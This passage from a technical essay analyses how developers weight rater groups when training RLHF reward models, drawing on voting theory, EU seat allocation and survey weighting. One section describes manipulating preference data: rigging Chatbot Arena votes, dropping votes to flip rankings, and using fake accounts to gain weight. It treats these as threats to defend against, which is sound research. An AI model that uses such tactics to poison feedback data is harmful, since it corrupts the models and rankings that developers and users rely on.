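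The theories become relevant again when a group reward behaves like a vote. This happens if the developer trains each group's reward model on majority labels, or if there are two answers per prompt and the developer rescales each group's scores separately for each prompt. In both cases, the size of the margin is lost. Suppose two groups are equally large, but the first usually splits 90–10 and the second 60–40. Their typical margins are 80 and 20 percentage points, so by Barberà and Jackson's formula the first group's verdicts should get four times the weight. Ordinary fitted reward models fall between means and votes. A developer who can correct the rewards should do that first, because a constant weight can't restore a margin that varies from prompt to prompt.

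### Diminishing returns to winning

Koriyama and colleagues offer an argument for compromise weights that does not depend on majority votes. They assume that a person's utility depends on how often decisions go the way they want, and that each further success is worth less than the one before. Let p_g be the frequency with which decisions match the wishes of g's members, and ψ(p) the resulting utility. The weights that maximize total utility satisfy

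w_g ∝ N_g · ψ′(p_g)

where ψ′ is the value of a slightly higher success rate. If every success is worth the same, ψ′ is constant and the formula gives population weights. If successes have diminishing value, people in large groups, who win more often, gain less from winning again, so their weight per person should be lower. The best weights are the same whether each country votes as a bloc or its delegates split in proportion to opinion at home.

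The formula justifies only a limited correction, because in this model even a group with no weight gets its way half the time by chance, so p_g always lies between 50% and 100%. If ψ is the logarithm, ψ′(p) is 1/p, and a member of the least successful group can have at most twice the weight of a member of the most successful one. With ψ(p) = √p, the limit is 1.4 times. Square-root weights for groups of 900 and 10 people give each member of the smaller group 9.5 times the weight of a member of the larger one. The formula supports this ratio only if an extra success is worth more than nine times as much to people who win half the time as to people who always win.

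It is also unclear whether good answers from a chatbot have diminishing value. Someone who has had nine helpful answers about a medical condition may care just as much about the tenth. The assumption seems more plausible for contested questions, where people who repeatedly see their view ignored may stop trusting the model.

### Seats in the European Parliament

The European Parliament uses such a compromise, called degressive proportionality. A larger country gets at least as many seats as a smaller one, but each of its members represents more people. The treaties also require each country to have between 6 and 96 seats. The European Council (2023) decision on the Parliament's current composition cites a limit of 750 members plus the president.

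In the European Parliament for 2024 to 2029, Germany has 96 seats, France 81, Poland 53, and Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta 6 each. Germany has about 83 million people and Malta about 0.56 million, so each German seat represents about 865,000 people and each Maltese seat about 93,000. A resident of Malta therefore has about nine times the representation of a resident of Germany. For these two countries, the seats match a power weight with α of about 0.55, but no single exponent fits the whole system because it sets a minimum and a maximum number of seats per country.

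The principle allows many allocations, and the Parliament is due to propose a permanent method by the end of 2026. One candidate is the Cambridge Compromise of 2011, which gives every country the same number of base seats and distributes the rest by population, up to the maximum. Pukelsheim and Grimmett's later *Power Compromise* (2024) is meant to represent both individual citizens and each country's citizens as a whole. Słomczyński and Życzkowski compared several families of formulas and found that they lead to rather similar allocations, because the legal limits on the minimum, maximum and total number of seats leave little room for them to differ.

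Seats must be whole numbers, and for some sets of populations, no allocation is degressively proportional after rounding. Experts therefore recommended applying the principle to the numbers before rounding. Training weights don't have this problem because they can be any fraction.

The base-seat idea carries over directly. A developer can reserve a share b of the total weight for equal division among the G groups and distribute the rest by population:

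w_g = b · (1/G) + (1 − b) · (N_g/N)

Because the objective is a sum, mixing equal and population weights is the same as maximizing b times the equal-weight total plus (1 − b) times the population-weight total. Each part has its own justification, and the developer chooses b according to how much they think communities should count relative to individuals. The exponent of 0.5 in square-root weights has no such direct interpretation. For groups of 900, 90 and 10 people, b = 0.3 gives weights of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. Compared with square-root weights, this gives the smallest group more weight and the middle group less.

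In the running example, Z wins if b is above 0.34. The choice of groups still matters, because splitting A into three gives X a total of 0.60 under both equal and population weights, so X wins whatever b is. A developer who reserves weight for communities therefore needs a list of communities that people would accept for reasons unrelated to the model, as European countries had before they began to argue about seats.

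## Arguments for and against weighting by data volume

Comparison-share weights depend only on how many comparisons each group supplied, which has no effect on population weights, equal weights or mixtures of the two. They usually arise by default, but a developer could choose them deliberately, and there are statistical and moral arguments for doing so.

### If every group has the same reward

Suppose all groups agree about which answers are better, and their raters' choices differ only by chance. Take one pair of answers with a true reward gap of 1, so that everyone picks the better answer with probability p = 0.73. The variance of the gap estimated from group g's n_g comparisons is then about

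1 / (n_g · p(1 − p))

A weighted average of the groups' estimates is right on average whatever the weights. Its variance is proportional to Σ w_g²/n_g, which is smallest when w_g is proportional to n_g. Weighting each group by its share of the comparisons therefore gives the most precise estimate, and pooled training does this automatically. The table shows how much less precise the estimate is under other weights in the running example, where A supplied 720 comparisons, B 2,520 and C 360.

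| Weights | Standard error of the estimated gap | Equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison-share | 0.038 | 3,600 |
| Equal | 0.051 | 1,972 |
| Population | 0.054 | 1,775 |

Using population weights would in effect discard half the data, which is wasteful if there is only one reward to estimate.

The calculation assumes that raters err independently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. If those conditions shift the choice probabilities of a fraction f of the raters by δ, the pooled choice rate shifts by f·δ, and collecting more comparisons from the same pool does not reduce it.

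Even a slight correlation between errors within a group changes the best weights. A standard formula in survey statistics treats n comparisons whose errors have a correlation of ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, B's 2,520 comparisons are equivalent to 96 independent ones, A's 720 to 88, and C's 360 to 78. The most precise weights are then 37% for B, 33% for A and 30% for C, much closer to equal weights than to the groups' shares of the comparisons. Nobody yet knows whether raters' errors are correlated to this degree.

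### If groups disagree

Collecting more data from a group makes the estimate of its preferences more precise, but it doesn't make the group more important. If the developer collects twice as many comparisons from group B, B still has the same number of members and the same amount at stake.

In the running example, the true gap between X and Y is +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. Weighting the groups' estimates by their share of comparisons gives −0.5, with a standard error of 0.04. Weighting them by population gives +0.3, with a standard error of 0.05. If the aim is the average over the target population, the more precise estimate is wrong by 0.8, about 20 times its standard error. More data in the same proportions would reduce the standard error without correcting this bias.

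In *What Are We Weighting For?*, the economists Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2015) also distinguish weighting for precision from weighting to make a sample representative or to estimate the average effect when effects differ between people. They find that researchers often assume one of these reasons applies when it does not.

Comparison-share weights can still be better when groups barely disagree. Suppose B and C both have a gap of 1. Comparison-share weights then have a smaller expected squared error than population weights only if A's gap is within about 0.1 of theirs, meaning A's raters pick the better answer between 71% and 75% of the time. With a hundredth of the data, A's gap could differ from theirs by roughly ten times as much, because chance errors would matter more.

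So a developer with very little data has a reason to use other groups' comparisons to improve its estimate of C's preferences, but this is not a reason to reduce C's weight. The developer can pull a noisy estimate for C toward the average of the other groups, moving it further the less precise it is, and then give C its intended weight in the sum.

### Participation

One moral argument for weighting by data volume is that people who use a model heavily have more at stake in how it behaves. The best support for this view comes from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, and that equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal. They define stakes as effects on a person's interests, so feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself entitle anyone to more power.

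They support the principle partly with a theorem about voting. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and each vote is weighted by the difference the decision makes to that voter, the option with the higher total benefit always wins. In the earlier example, where 70% of people gain 1 from the first answer and 30% lose 3, the second answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7.

But the theorem requires weights that change with every pair of options, and a person's total number of comparisons is the same for every pair. The argument works better within a topic, because if people choose their own subjects, those with the most at stake in a topic will probably rate more answers about it. Shares of the comparisons on that topic would then partly reflect stakes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also want votes to reflect how decisions affect people, but they argue that Brighouse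 and Fleurbaey's way of setting the weights faces serious objections, and they defend a different one.

Even if heavy users should count for more, the number of comparisons is a poor measure of use. Suppose two groups send the same number of requests, but one rates 4% of the answers and the other rates 1%. Weighting by comparisons gives the first group four times the weight of the second, even though both use the model equally. A developer who wants to weight by use can count requests instead.

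Free time, pay and access also affect how many comparisons people provide. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a survey of crowd workers in which 82% named payment as the main incentive for joining a new study with several sessions. A developer who pays one group more per task will therefore tend to get more comparisons from it, even though the model's behavior matters no more to its members than before. People who work two jobs, or live in countries where the product is unavailable, may have a large stake in the model's behavior and provide no comparisons.

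With comparison shares, as with weights based on current users, people whom a model serves badly may leave and lose their influence. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates this process. Each user tends to choose the model closest to their own politics, with a bonus for staying with the one they already use, and each model moves toward the average feedback of its current users.

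Another argument is that people who put in more effort have earned more influence. This is somewhat persuasive for volunteers, but paid raters have already received money for their work. The number of comparisons is also a poor measure of effort. In the running example, B's raters supply six times as many comparisons per task as A's, but ranking four answers probably does not take six times as long as choosing between two.

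### Expertise

On factual questions, the judgments of raters who know more should count for more. If raters make independent errors, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). This weight is about 2 for an expert who is right 88% of the time and about 0.5 for a layperson who is right 62% of the time, so one expert's judgment should count as much as four laypeople's.

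These weights depend on how reliable each judgment is, not on how many judgments a person has made. The more reliable judges may even supply a smaller share of the comparisons, because experts are expensive. If an expert comparison costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and the developer splits the budget evenly between the two groups, experts supply only 9% of the comparisons.

Many different people judging the same question can make up for a lack of expertise. A majority of 25 independent people who are each right 62% of the time is right about 89% of the time, slightly more often than the expert. But one person who answers 25 similar questions from the same mistaken belief will tend to repeat the mistake, so the number of raters matters more than the number of comparisons.

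Expertise is a much weaker reason for extra weight when the question is what people want. A doctor knows more than most patients about the right dose of a drug, but has no special authority over how blunt a chatbot should be with them. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people several votes because he thought they understood the issues better and could be more impartial. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call the scheme unacceptable, although they accept unequal votes based on how much each person has at stake.

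### Three roles for raters

Whether volume should count depends on why the developer asks raters for their judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority because of whom they represent, in which case the designers should follow the raters' decision even if they disagree with it.

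Coyne writes mainly about selecting raters and combining their judgments, but the roles also have implications for weights. The examples in the table are Coyne's.

| Role | Example | Weighting it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Comparison-share, adjusted for how well raters match the designers |
| Evidence about facts | Is the model right about a drug dose? | By reliability, with a discount for shared errors |
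| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | By each group's share of that community |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | By population, perhaps with more for small minorities |

Weighting groups by their share of the comparisons fits the extension role best. If all raters try to reproduce the same designers' preferences, there is a single reward to estimate, and the efficiency argument applies. Coyne considers worries about representation misplaced in this case. InstructGPT is an example, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. A group that supplies 70% of the comparisons then has extra influence only to the extent that its raters fail to imitate the researchers.

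Bai and colleagues instead let Anthropic's workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classifies as the evidence role. About 20 people supplied most of the early data, so weighting by share of comparisons would have given a few people's interpretations far more weight than they deserve as independent evidence.

Data volume should not affect a group's weight when raters serve as an authority. In Coyne's account, raters gain authority because they are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. Rating more answers does not make anyone more representative. Coyne notes that some people want minorities to have a say even when they are too few to get one by numbers alone, which would support the compromises between equal and population weights.

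A rater often has several roles in one comparison. Someone who prefers one answer about vaccines may be responding to its accuracy, tone and politics, and no single weight suits all three. Coyne finds that most instructions leave raters unsure which role they have, and recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities. A developer who does this could use comparison-share weights for tone and population weights for politics, but would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward.

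### How cheaply a group can buy influence

Comparison-share weights also let people gain influence by rating more. Suppose a group has supplied a share s of n comparisons, and adds m more while nobody else adds any. Its new share is (sn + m)/(n + m). Setting this equal to one half gives

m = n(1 − 2s)

A group that supplied 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons needs to add 8,000 more to reach half of the new total. At 30 seconds each, that is about 67 hours of work, which one person could do in two weeks. If everyone else has the opposite preference with equal strength, the fitted reward changes sign when the group's share passes half.

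A group needs to add far fewer comparisons to gain the same weight on one topic than to gain it overall. Suppose 400 of 10,000 comparisons are about religion, and the group made 10% of the comparisons both on religion and overall. Adding 320 comparisons about religion would give the group half the weight on that topic. Its overall share would rise only to about 13%, so a developer who monitors overall shares might not notice.

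Research on public rankings of AI models gives some idea of how well such efforts work. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulates adding 20,000 votes to past data from Chatbot Arena. Voting only in contests that included a chosen model raised that model 4 places on average. Voting strategically in all contests raised it about 10, so the choice of comparisons mattered as well as their number. The simulation assumed that the attacker could see which models were competing, which the site normally hides until after the vote.

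Withholding comparisons is less promising for a group under comparison-share weights, because it lowers the group's own weight. But leaving out the right comparisons can change the result of a close contest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing two votes, 0.003% of the data, changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model. Few raters could know which votes would matter this much, but a company that filters the data could find out. Rankings give each model a single score, so a reward model may respond differently when comparisons are removed.

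Other groups can respond by adding data of their own. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested groups that coordinated changes to the data used by text classifiers and recommender systems. In some cases, a group that succeeded alone became up to 75% less effective when a second group acted at the same time. With comparison-share weights, if everyone else matched the group's 8,000 new comparisons with 8,000 of their own, the group's share would fall from 50% to 35%, and the advantage would go to whoever could keep supplying comparisons longest.

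Some groups are also better organized than others. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), a review of research on data strikes and coordinated changes to data, notes the problem of free riding. Each member benefits from the group's influence whether or not they help, so many will leave the work to others. Weighting by volume therefore favors groups with committed activists or paid staff over larger groups with scattered interests.

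Existing theory on honest reporting mostly leaves out the influence people gain by rating more answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if people always choose the option they prefer, pooled training gives raters no reason to lie, provided that their weights do not depend on what they report. But the theorem does not rule out a benefit from rating more answers, which raises a person's weight and so moves the model toward that person's ideal.

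Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise give every rater a fixed set of examples. They show that one dishonest rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that maximizes total welfare. Methods that completely remove the incentive to lie can also perform badly. With k raters, their worst case is at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, because they must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

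### Caps and fake accounts

A limit on comparisons per rater makes it harder to gain influence through volume. Suppose the 10,000 comparisons came from 1,000 raters who made 10 each, and 100 of these raters belong to the group. Without a limit, one member could add all 8,000 comparisons, but with a limit of 10 per rater, the group would need 800 new raters. That is a serious obstacle if each rater has to be a different person, but not if one person can open several accounts.

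A tighter cap does not solve this problem. If the limit is 5, honest raters supply only 5,000 comparisons, and 800 fake accounts still give the group half the total by submitting 4,000 comparisons instead of 8,000. If the developer counts every rater once regardless of how much they rated, each fake account needs only one comparison, so 800 are enough.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. It gives no extra weight to raters who supply more data and, under certain assumptions, leaves little incentive to lie. But it counts each fake account as a person. Kim and colleagues propose a cap on how much a group can gain by misreporting, set higher for groups with a larger share of the population. Their method infers population shares from the comparisons, so fake comparisons can raise a group's cap.

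A developer can instead fix each group's total weight. If C has 10% of the weight, its share stays at 10% even if it submits another 8,000 comparisons. Outsiders could still gain influence by posing as members of a group. Suppose the 1,000 raters are 600 from A, 300 from B and 100 from C, each rater within a group counts equally, and someone creates 100 fake accounts. The table shows what share of the total weight those accounts would control.

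| Weighting | Accounts posing as A | Accounts posing as B | Accounts posing as C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater counts once, no group weights | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Fixed population weights | 8.6% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Fixed equal weights | 4.8% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

With population weights, a small group has little influence, so joining it brings little. With equal weights, the same accounts would take half of C's one-third share of the total weight. Developers who give small groups extra weight therefore have the most reason to check who belongs to those groups, but members of a vulnerable minority may be the least willing to prove their identity.

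## Setting the weights deliberately during training

A developer who has decided on target weights can impose them by changing the loss, changing the data, or fitting a reward model to each group and adding the models' scores. The methods need different information about the raters, and most of them reduce precision. To show by how much, suppose the running example has 10,000 comparisons, with 2,000 from A, 7,000 from B and 1,000 from C.

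### Weighting the loss

The correction that needs the least information gives every rater the same total weight:

L = (1/R) Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_i ℓ_ij

R is the number of raters, n_j is the number of comparisons by rater j, and ℓ_ij is the logistic loss on that rater's i-th comparison. Sortition-weighted training uses this correction. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but nothing else about that person. If 60 of 100 raters belong to A, 30 to B and 10 to C, and these shares match the population, the groups get population weights. If only 40 belong to A, A gets 40% of the weight, whatever its share of the population.

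A developer who knows each rater's group can instead multiply every comparison's loss by the group's target share divided by its share of the data:

L = (1/n) Σ_i ω_i ℓ_i, where ω_i = w_g / s_g for a comparison from group g

Group g supplies n·s_g of the n comparisons. Weighting each of them by w_g/s_g makes the group's part of the average loss w_g L_g, so the total is Σ w_g L_g. With population weights, each comparison from A counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times, each from B counts 0.43 times, and each from C counts once. This raises the fitted probability that X beats Y from 38% to 57%, the same as if comparisons had been collected in proportion to population. The same multipliers work for DPO. They correct the groups' shares, but the model still averages choice rates instead of utilities.

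Statisticians call this importance weighting. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) uses a version of it to train a model that extracts what patients express in their messages. Each example's weight is one divided by the frequency of the rarest content category it contains, and the loss is divided by the sum of the weights. The same formula would give groups of raters equal total weight, because each of a group's n_g comparisons would have a weight of 1/n_g, for a total of 1.

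### The cost in precision

Weights that differ from the comparison shares reduce precision, as shown earlier. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, define as

n_eff = (Σ ω_i)² / Σ ω_i²

With ω_i = w_g/s_g, the weights add up to n and their squares to n Σ(w_g²/s_g), so the formula becomes

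n_eff = n / Σ (w_g² / s_g)

For population weights, the sum is 0.36/0.2 + 0.09/0.7 + 0.01/0.1 = 2.03, so 10,000 comparisons are as precise as about 4,930 equally weighted ones. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons left if the developer instead discards some until the groups have the right shares.

| Target weights | Weight per comparison (A, B, C) | Effective sample size | Comparisons left after discarding |
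|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison-share | 1, 1, 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Square root of population | 2.36, 0.48, 1.93 | 6,060 | 4,230 |
| Equal | 1.67, 0.48, 3.33 | 5,480 | 3,000 |
| Population | 3, 0.43, 1 | 4,930 | 3,330 |

Population weights reduce the effective sample size by a factor of 2.03, and group A accounts for 1.8 of that. Collecting 4,000 more comparisons from A would raise the effective sample size from 4,930 to about 12,070, while 4,000 more from B would raise it only to about 5,050.

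Counting every rater once can reduce the effective sample size even more if people contribute very different numbers of comparisons. Suppose 50 raters make one comparison each and another 50 make 99 each. A single comparison by someone in the first group then counts as much as all 99 by someone in the second, and the effective sample size of the 5,000 comparisons is only 198. The formula overstates the loss, because it treats 99 comparisons by one person as 99 independent pieces of evidence about the population. Even so, a developer who plans to count each rater once has good reason to ask everyone for a similar number of comparisons.

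### Resampling and quotas

Resampling changes how often training uses comparisons instead of how much each one counts. The developer draws comparisons at random with probability proportional to ω_i. With population weights, about 6,000 of 10,000 draws would come from A, so each of A's 2,000 comparisons would appear three times on average. This repetition can lead the network to memorize them.

Resampling can make training steps more even than a weighted loss does. An ordinary batch of 10 comparisons has a 35% chance of including none from C. With a weighted loss and equal weights, each comparison from C that does appear counts 3.3 times, so C has no influence on some steps and a lot on others. A developer who resamples can give each group its intended share of every batch.

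Discarding B's surplus comparisons avoids repetition but wastes data. Under population weights, it would leave only 3,330 comparisons, while weighting achieves an effective sample size of 4,930.

A developer can use quotas to set each group's share of the comparisons before collection begins. If the developer collects 6,000 comparisons from A, 3,000 from B and 1,000 from C, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the full 10,000. The quota has to apply to comparisons as well as people, since the raters in the running example already matched the population exactly.

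If some groups cost more to recruit, collecting comparisons in proportion to w_g/√c_g and then weighting the loss gives the most precise estimate for a given budget. Here c_g is the cost of one comparison from group g. For example, if comparisons from C cost four times as much as the others, the best shares for population weights are 63% from A, 32% from B and 5% from C, with a weight of 1.9 on each comparison from C.

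### Post-stratification and raking

Populations divide along several lines at once, such as age, sex and region. Post-stratification weights each combination, or cell, such as women over 70 in Seoul, by the ratio of its target share to its data share. It requires population figures for each cell, and it fails if a cell has people in the population but no data. It would fail in the earlier example where B made no comparisons about religion, because no multiplier can turn zero comparisons into 30% of the weight.

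Suppose a dataset overrepresents young people and city dwellers. The population is 40% young and 50% urban, but nobody knows how many people are both. Raking can still be used because it requires only the totals for each characteristic. The developer adjusts the weights to match the population's share of young people, then its share of city dwellers, and repeats the cycle until both match.

| Share of the weight | Young, urban | Young, rural | Old, urban | Old, rural |
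|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before raking | 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| After matching age | 33.3% | 6.7% | 30% | 30% |
| After matching area | 26.3% | 9.1% | 23.7% | 40.9% |
| After repeating until both match | 29.1% | 10.9% | 20.9% | 39.1% |
| Final weight per comparison | 0.58 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.96 |

Raking also works when groups overlap. For example, a developer can match the population's shares of both rural people and Muslims without counting a rural Muslim twice.

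However, raking preserves the association between characteristics in the data. In the table, the odds of living in a city are five times as high for the young as for the old, both before and after raking. If the true population were 25% young urban, 15% young rural, 25% old urban and 35% old rural, the totals for age and area would be the same, but raking would still give young rural people 10.9% of the weight instead of 15%.

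Song and Hong tested both methods on a million fictional Koreans that NVIDIA generated for use with language models. They divided the records into 204 cells by sex, age and province. Before adjustment, the share of any subgroup made up of these cells could be wrong by up to 1.81 percentage points. Raking reduced this maximum error to 0.73 points, and post-stratification reduced it to zero by construction. The raking weights ranged only from 0.91 to 1.09, so they reduced precision very little. But the target, the official population distribution, moved by 1.6 points on the same measure in 15 months.

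Neither method corrects for differences within a cell. Song and Hong cite a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. Chatbot ratings may have a similar bias, because people who take part in online studies may want different things from a chatbot than others of the same age, sex and region.

### Adding up group reward models

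A developer can also fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, instead of the single model used so far, put the scores on a common scale, and train the policy on the weighted sum Σ w_g r̂_g. The weights then apply to rewards instead of losses, which brings the result closer to the utilitarian objective. In the running example the difference is small: the gap between X and Y is 0.28 with the weighted loss and 0.30 with the weighted sum. With the earlier utilities of +1 for 70% of people and −3 for 30%, the two methods choose opposite answers.

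Separate models also let the developer change the weights without refitting any reward model. Weighting still reduces precision, though. If all comparisons are about equally informative, the effective sample size for population weights is again 4,930. Each group's model is also fitted only to that group's data, so even preferences that all groups share must be estimated separately for each group.

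### Trimming extreme weights

Survey researchers often limit large weights so that a few people cannot dominate an estimate. The polling rules that Song and Hong describe restrict weights for sex, age and region to between 0.7 and 1.5. The table shows the running example under two limits, with the limited weights rescaled to sum to 1.

| Limit on the weight per comparison | Total weights (A, B, C) | Effective sample size | Top answer under the weighted sum |
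|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 30%, 10% | 4,930 | X |
| At most 2 | 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% | 6,220 | X |
| Between 0.7 and 1.5 | 34%, 55%, 11% | 8,870 | Y |

Trimming makes the estimate more precise by moving it back toward comparison-share weights, and the Korean limits move it far enough to change the winner. Under those rules, a pollster with this sample would have to interview more people from A.

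Even the milder limit does more harm than good with this much data. It lowers the weighted gap between X and Y from its true value of 0.30 to 0.125, a bias of 0.175. If all 10,000 comparisons concerned this pair, the limit would reduce the standard error only from 0.032 to 0.028. Trimming lowers the expected squared error only if the pair has fewer than about 70 comparisons. It is therefore most useful for small cells, such as one where two raters would each get 30 times the usual weight. Such a cell could instead be merged with a similar one.

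### Why weights can fade in large networks

A weighted loss matters when a model has to accept errors on some comparisons to do better on others. A large enough network may avoid this tradeoff by fitting every comparison. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that the weights can then lose their effect.

The logistic loss explains how this happens. Let m be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. When m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight of ω changes it to

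ω · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln ω))

A weight of 3 is thus equivalent to lowering the gap by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. That is a large change when typical gaps are about 2 but a small one when they have grown to 20. If the network predicts every training comparison correctly, it can always reduce the loss by making the gaps larger, so longer training makes the weights matter less. Earlier theory shows that for simple linear models, the final decision boundary depends only on where the data points lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the analysis to deep networks.

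Byrd and Lipton trained neural networks to distinguish images of cats from images of dogs, weighting either class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data they no longer had a clear effect on the share of test images classified as dogs. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed, about the same as the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point. Removing some images from one class did have a lasting effect, probably because it changed which images the network had to fit.

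The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, the results under the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually stop after three or four. Stopping early therefore preserves much of the effect, as does an L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters and keeps the gaps from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the gaps and did not help. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models respond less to weights, and that changing the scores inside the loss can work where multiplying the loss does not.

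The effect of giving a group a weight of 3 depends on how long training runs and how strong the penalty is. A developer therefore has to check the result by measuring how well the reward model predicts each group's choices on new comparisons.

Reward models are less prone to this problem than Byrd and Lipton's image classifiers, because they are often trained for only one pass over the data and because no reward model can fit both raters when they disagree about the same pair. But in datasets such as PRISM, where participants write their own prompts, two people seldom judge the same pair, so a large network trained for long enough could memorize both groups' choices.

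Recent tests confirm that weighting comparisons can improve reward models. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, calculated how changing each comparison's weight would affect the finished model's loss on a small target dataset, then adjusted the weights to reduce that loss. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 155,577 comparisons from Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, and tested it on science, mathematics and coding. The loss on new comparisons fell from 0.663 to 0.557, while guessing would give 0.693. Weights learned on the small model also improved models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters trained in a single pass over the data.

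Driss and colleagues chose each weight for its effect on the target data, without regard to the rater's group. Applying the same fixed multiplier to everyone in a group may have less effect. Zhao and colleagues tested group weights by counting comparisons from users with minority preferences more heavily, using a reward model that receives information about each user.

| Benchmark and method | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
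|---|---|---|
| DSP, no weights | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| DSP, minority weighted up | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| DSP, further training on minority data only | 82.73% | 49.41% |
| Personal-LLM, no weights | 70.33% | 89.29% |
| Personal-LLM, minority weighted up | 73.33% | 90.12% |

On DSP, the minority gained 3 points and the majority lost 2. On Personal-LLM, both groups gained. Training further on minority data alone, the extreme case, left the model no better than guessing for the DSP majority.

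### Groups with too few raters

Giving a group more weight does not make up for having too few raters from it. Suppose group C's 1,000 comparisons come from five raters, and the reward gaps on some pair have a standard deviation of 1 across C's members. The five raters' average will typically miss the group's true average by about 0.45, however many comparisons each of them makes. With 50 raters, the typical error would be 0.14. A larger weight magnifies the error. With five raters, group C adds an error of about 0.045 to the weighted sum at a weight of 10%, and about 0.15 at a weight of one third.

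Adding more raters won't help if they are also untypical of their group. For example, nearly all of PRISM's Middle Eastern participants are from Israel, so changing the region's weight can't show what people in Egypt or Iran prefer.

One response is to borrow information from other groups. Mukherjee and colleagues' SharedRep-RLHF assumes that the groups care about the same few underlying qualities but in different proportions. A group's reward parameters are

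θ_g = B · v_g

The matrix B turns an answer's long list of features into K shared qualities, and v_g gives the importance of each quality to group g. Everyone's comparisons help to estimate B, so the group's own comparisons have to determine only the K numbers in v_g. K was 2 in a task about film reviews and 16 in one about mathematics problems.

Mukherjee and colleagues state that every group's estimation error shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size, not the group's own. This can't hold for arbitrarily small groups, because a group that supplied no comparisons would have no data to determine v_g. A more modest conclusion is that a small group needs fewer comparisons of its own if it really shares the others' qualities.

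One experiment compared the method with the separate reward models described earlier, using simulated preferences and small language models. The policy was again trained for the worse-off group, but the reward models could also be used in a weighted sum. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, separate | Film reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
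|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority had little data. On mathematics problems, it hurt when the minority's share was 15% or more, perhaps because there was then enough data to learn minority preferences that the shared qualities could not express.

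Another response is to collect more judgments where they are most needed. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who has AI models predict how each person would judge every comparison, and can afford to replace only some of the predictions with the person's real answer. The value of asking person i about comparison j is approximately

(s_ij / M) · w_i · (U_i + ε)^(ρ − 1)

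Here s_ij is the expected squared error of the AI label, M is the number of comparisons per person, w_i is the person's weight, and U_i is the current accuracy of that person's labels. The small number ε keeps the formula well behaved. If ρ is 1, only expected improvement and weight matter. A lower ρ favors people whose labels are still inaccurate. The weights determine whose labels become accurate, but every comparison counts equally in the training loss.

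Modest weights can redirect much of the budget. In tests with ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a random 10% of people sent them more than a third of the questions. Their labels became 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate, but average accuracy across all people fell. Setting ρ to −5 softened this effect, because further questions became less valuable as the favored group's labels improved.

Ding and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters using real answers for 20% of the comparisons and AI labels for the rest. Replacing every AI label with a real answer would improve the model's predictions of people's preferences, and their method achieved 75% to 86% of that improvement on average. BAL-PM, an earlier method for choosing questions, achieved 50% to 59%.

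The choice of whom to favor mattered much less after training. Across four settings of the weights and ρ, each measure of the trained model's accuracy for people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 percentage points, while the gain over choosing questions at random was at least 0.37 points. In these tests, finding the labels that the AI models got wrong affected accuracy more than giving one group priority. Ding and colleagues used synthetic preferences and simulated the collection, so the weights might matter more for real groups with sharper disagreements.

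### When group labels are missing

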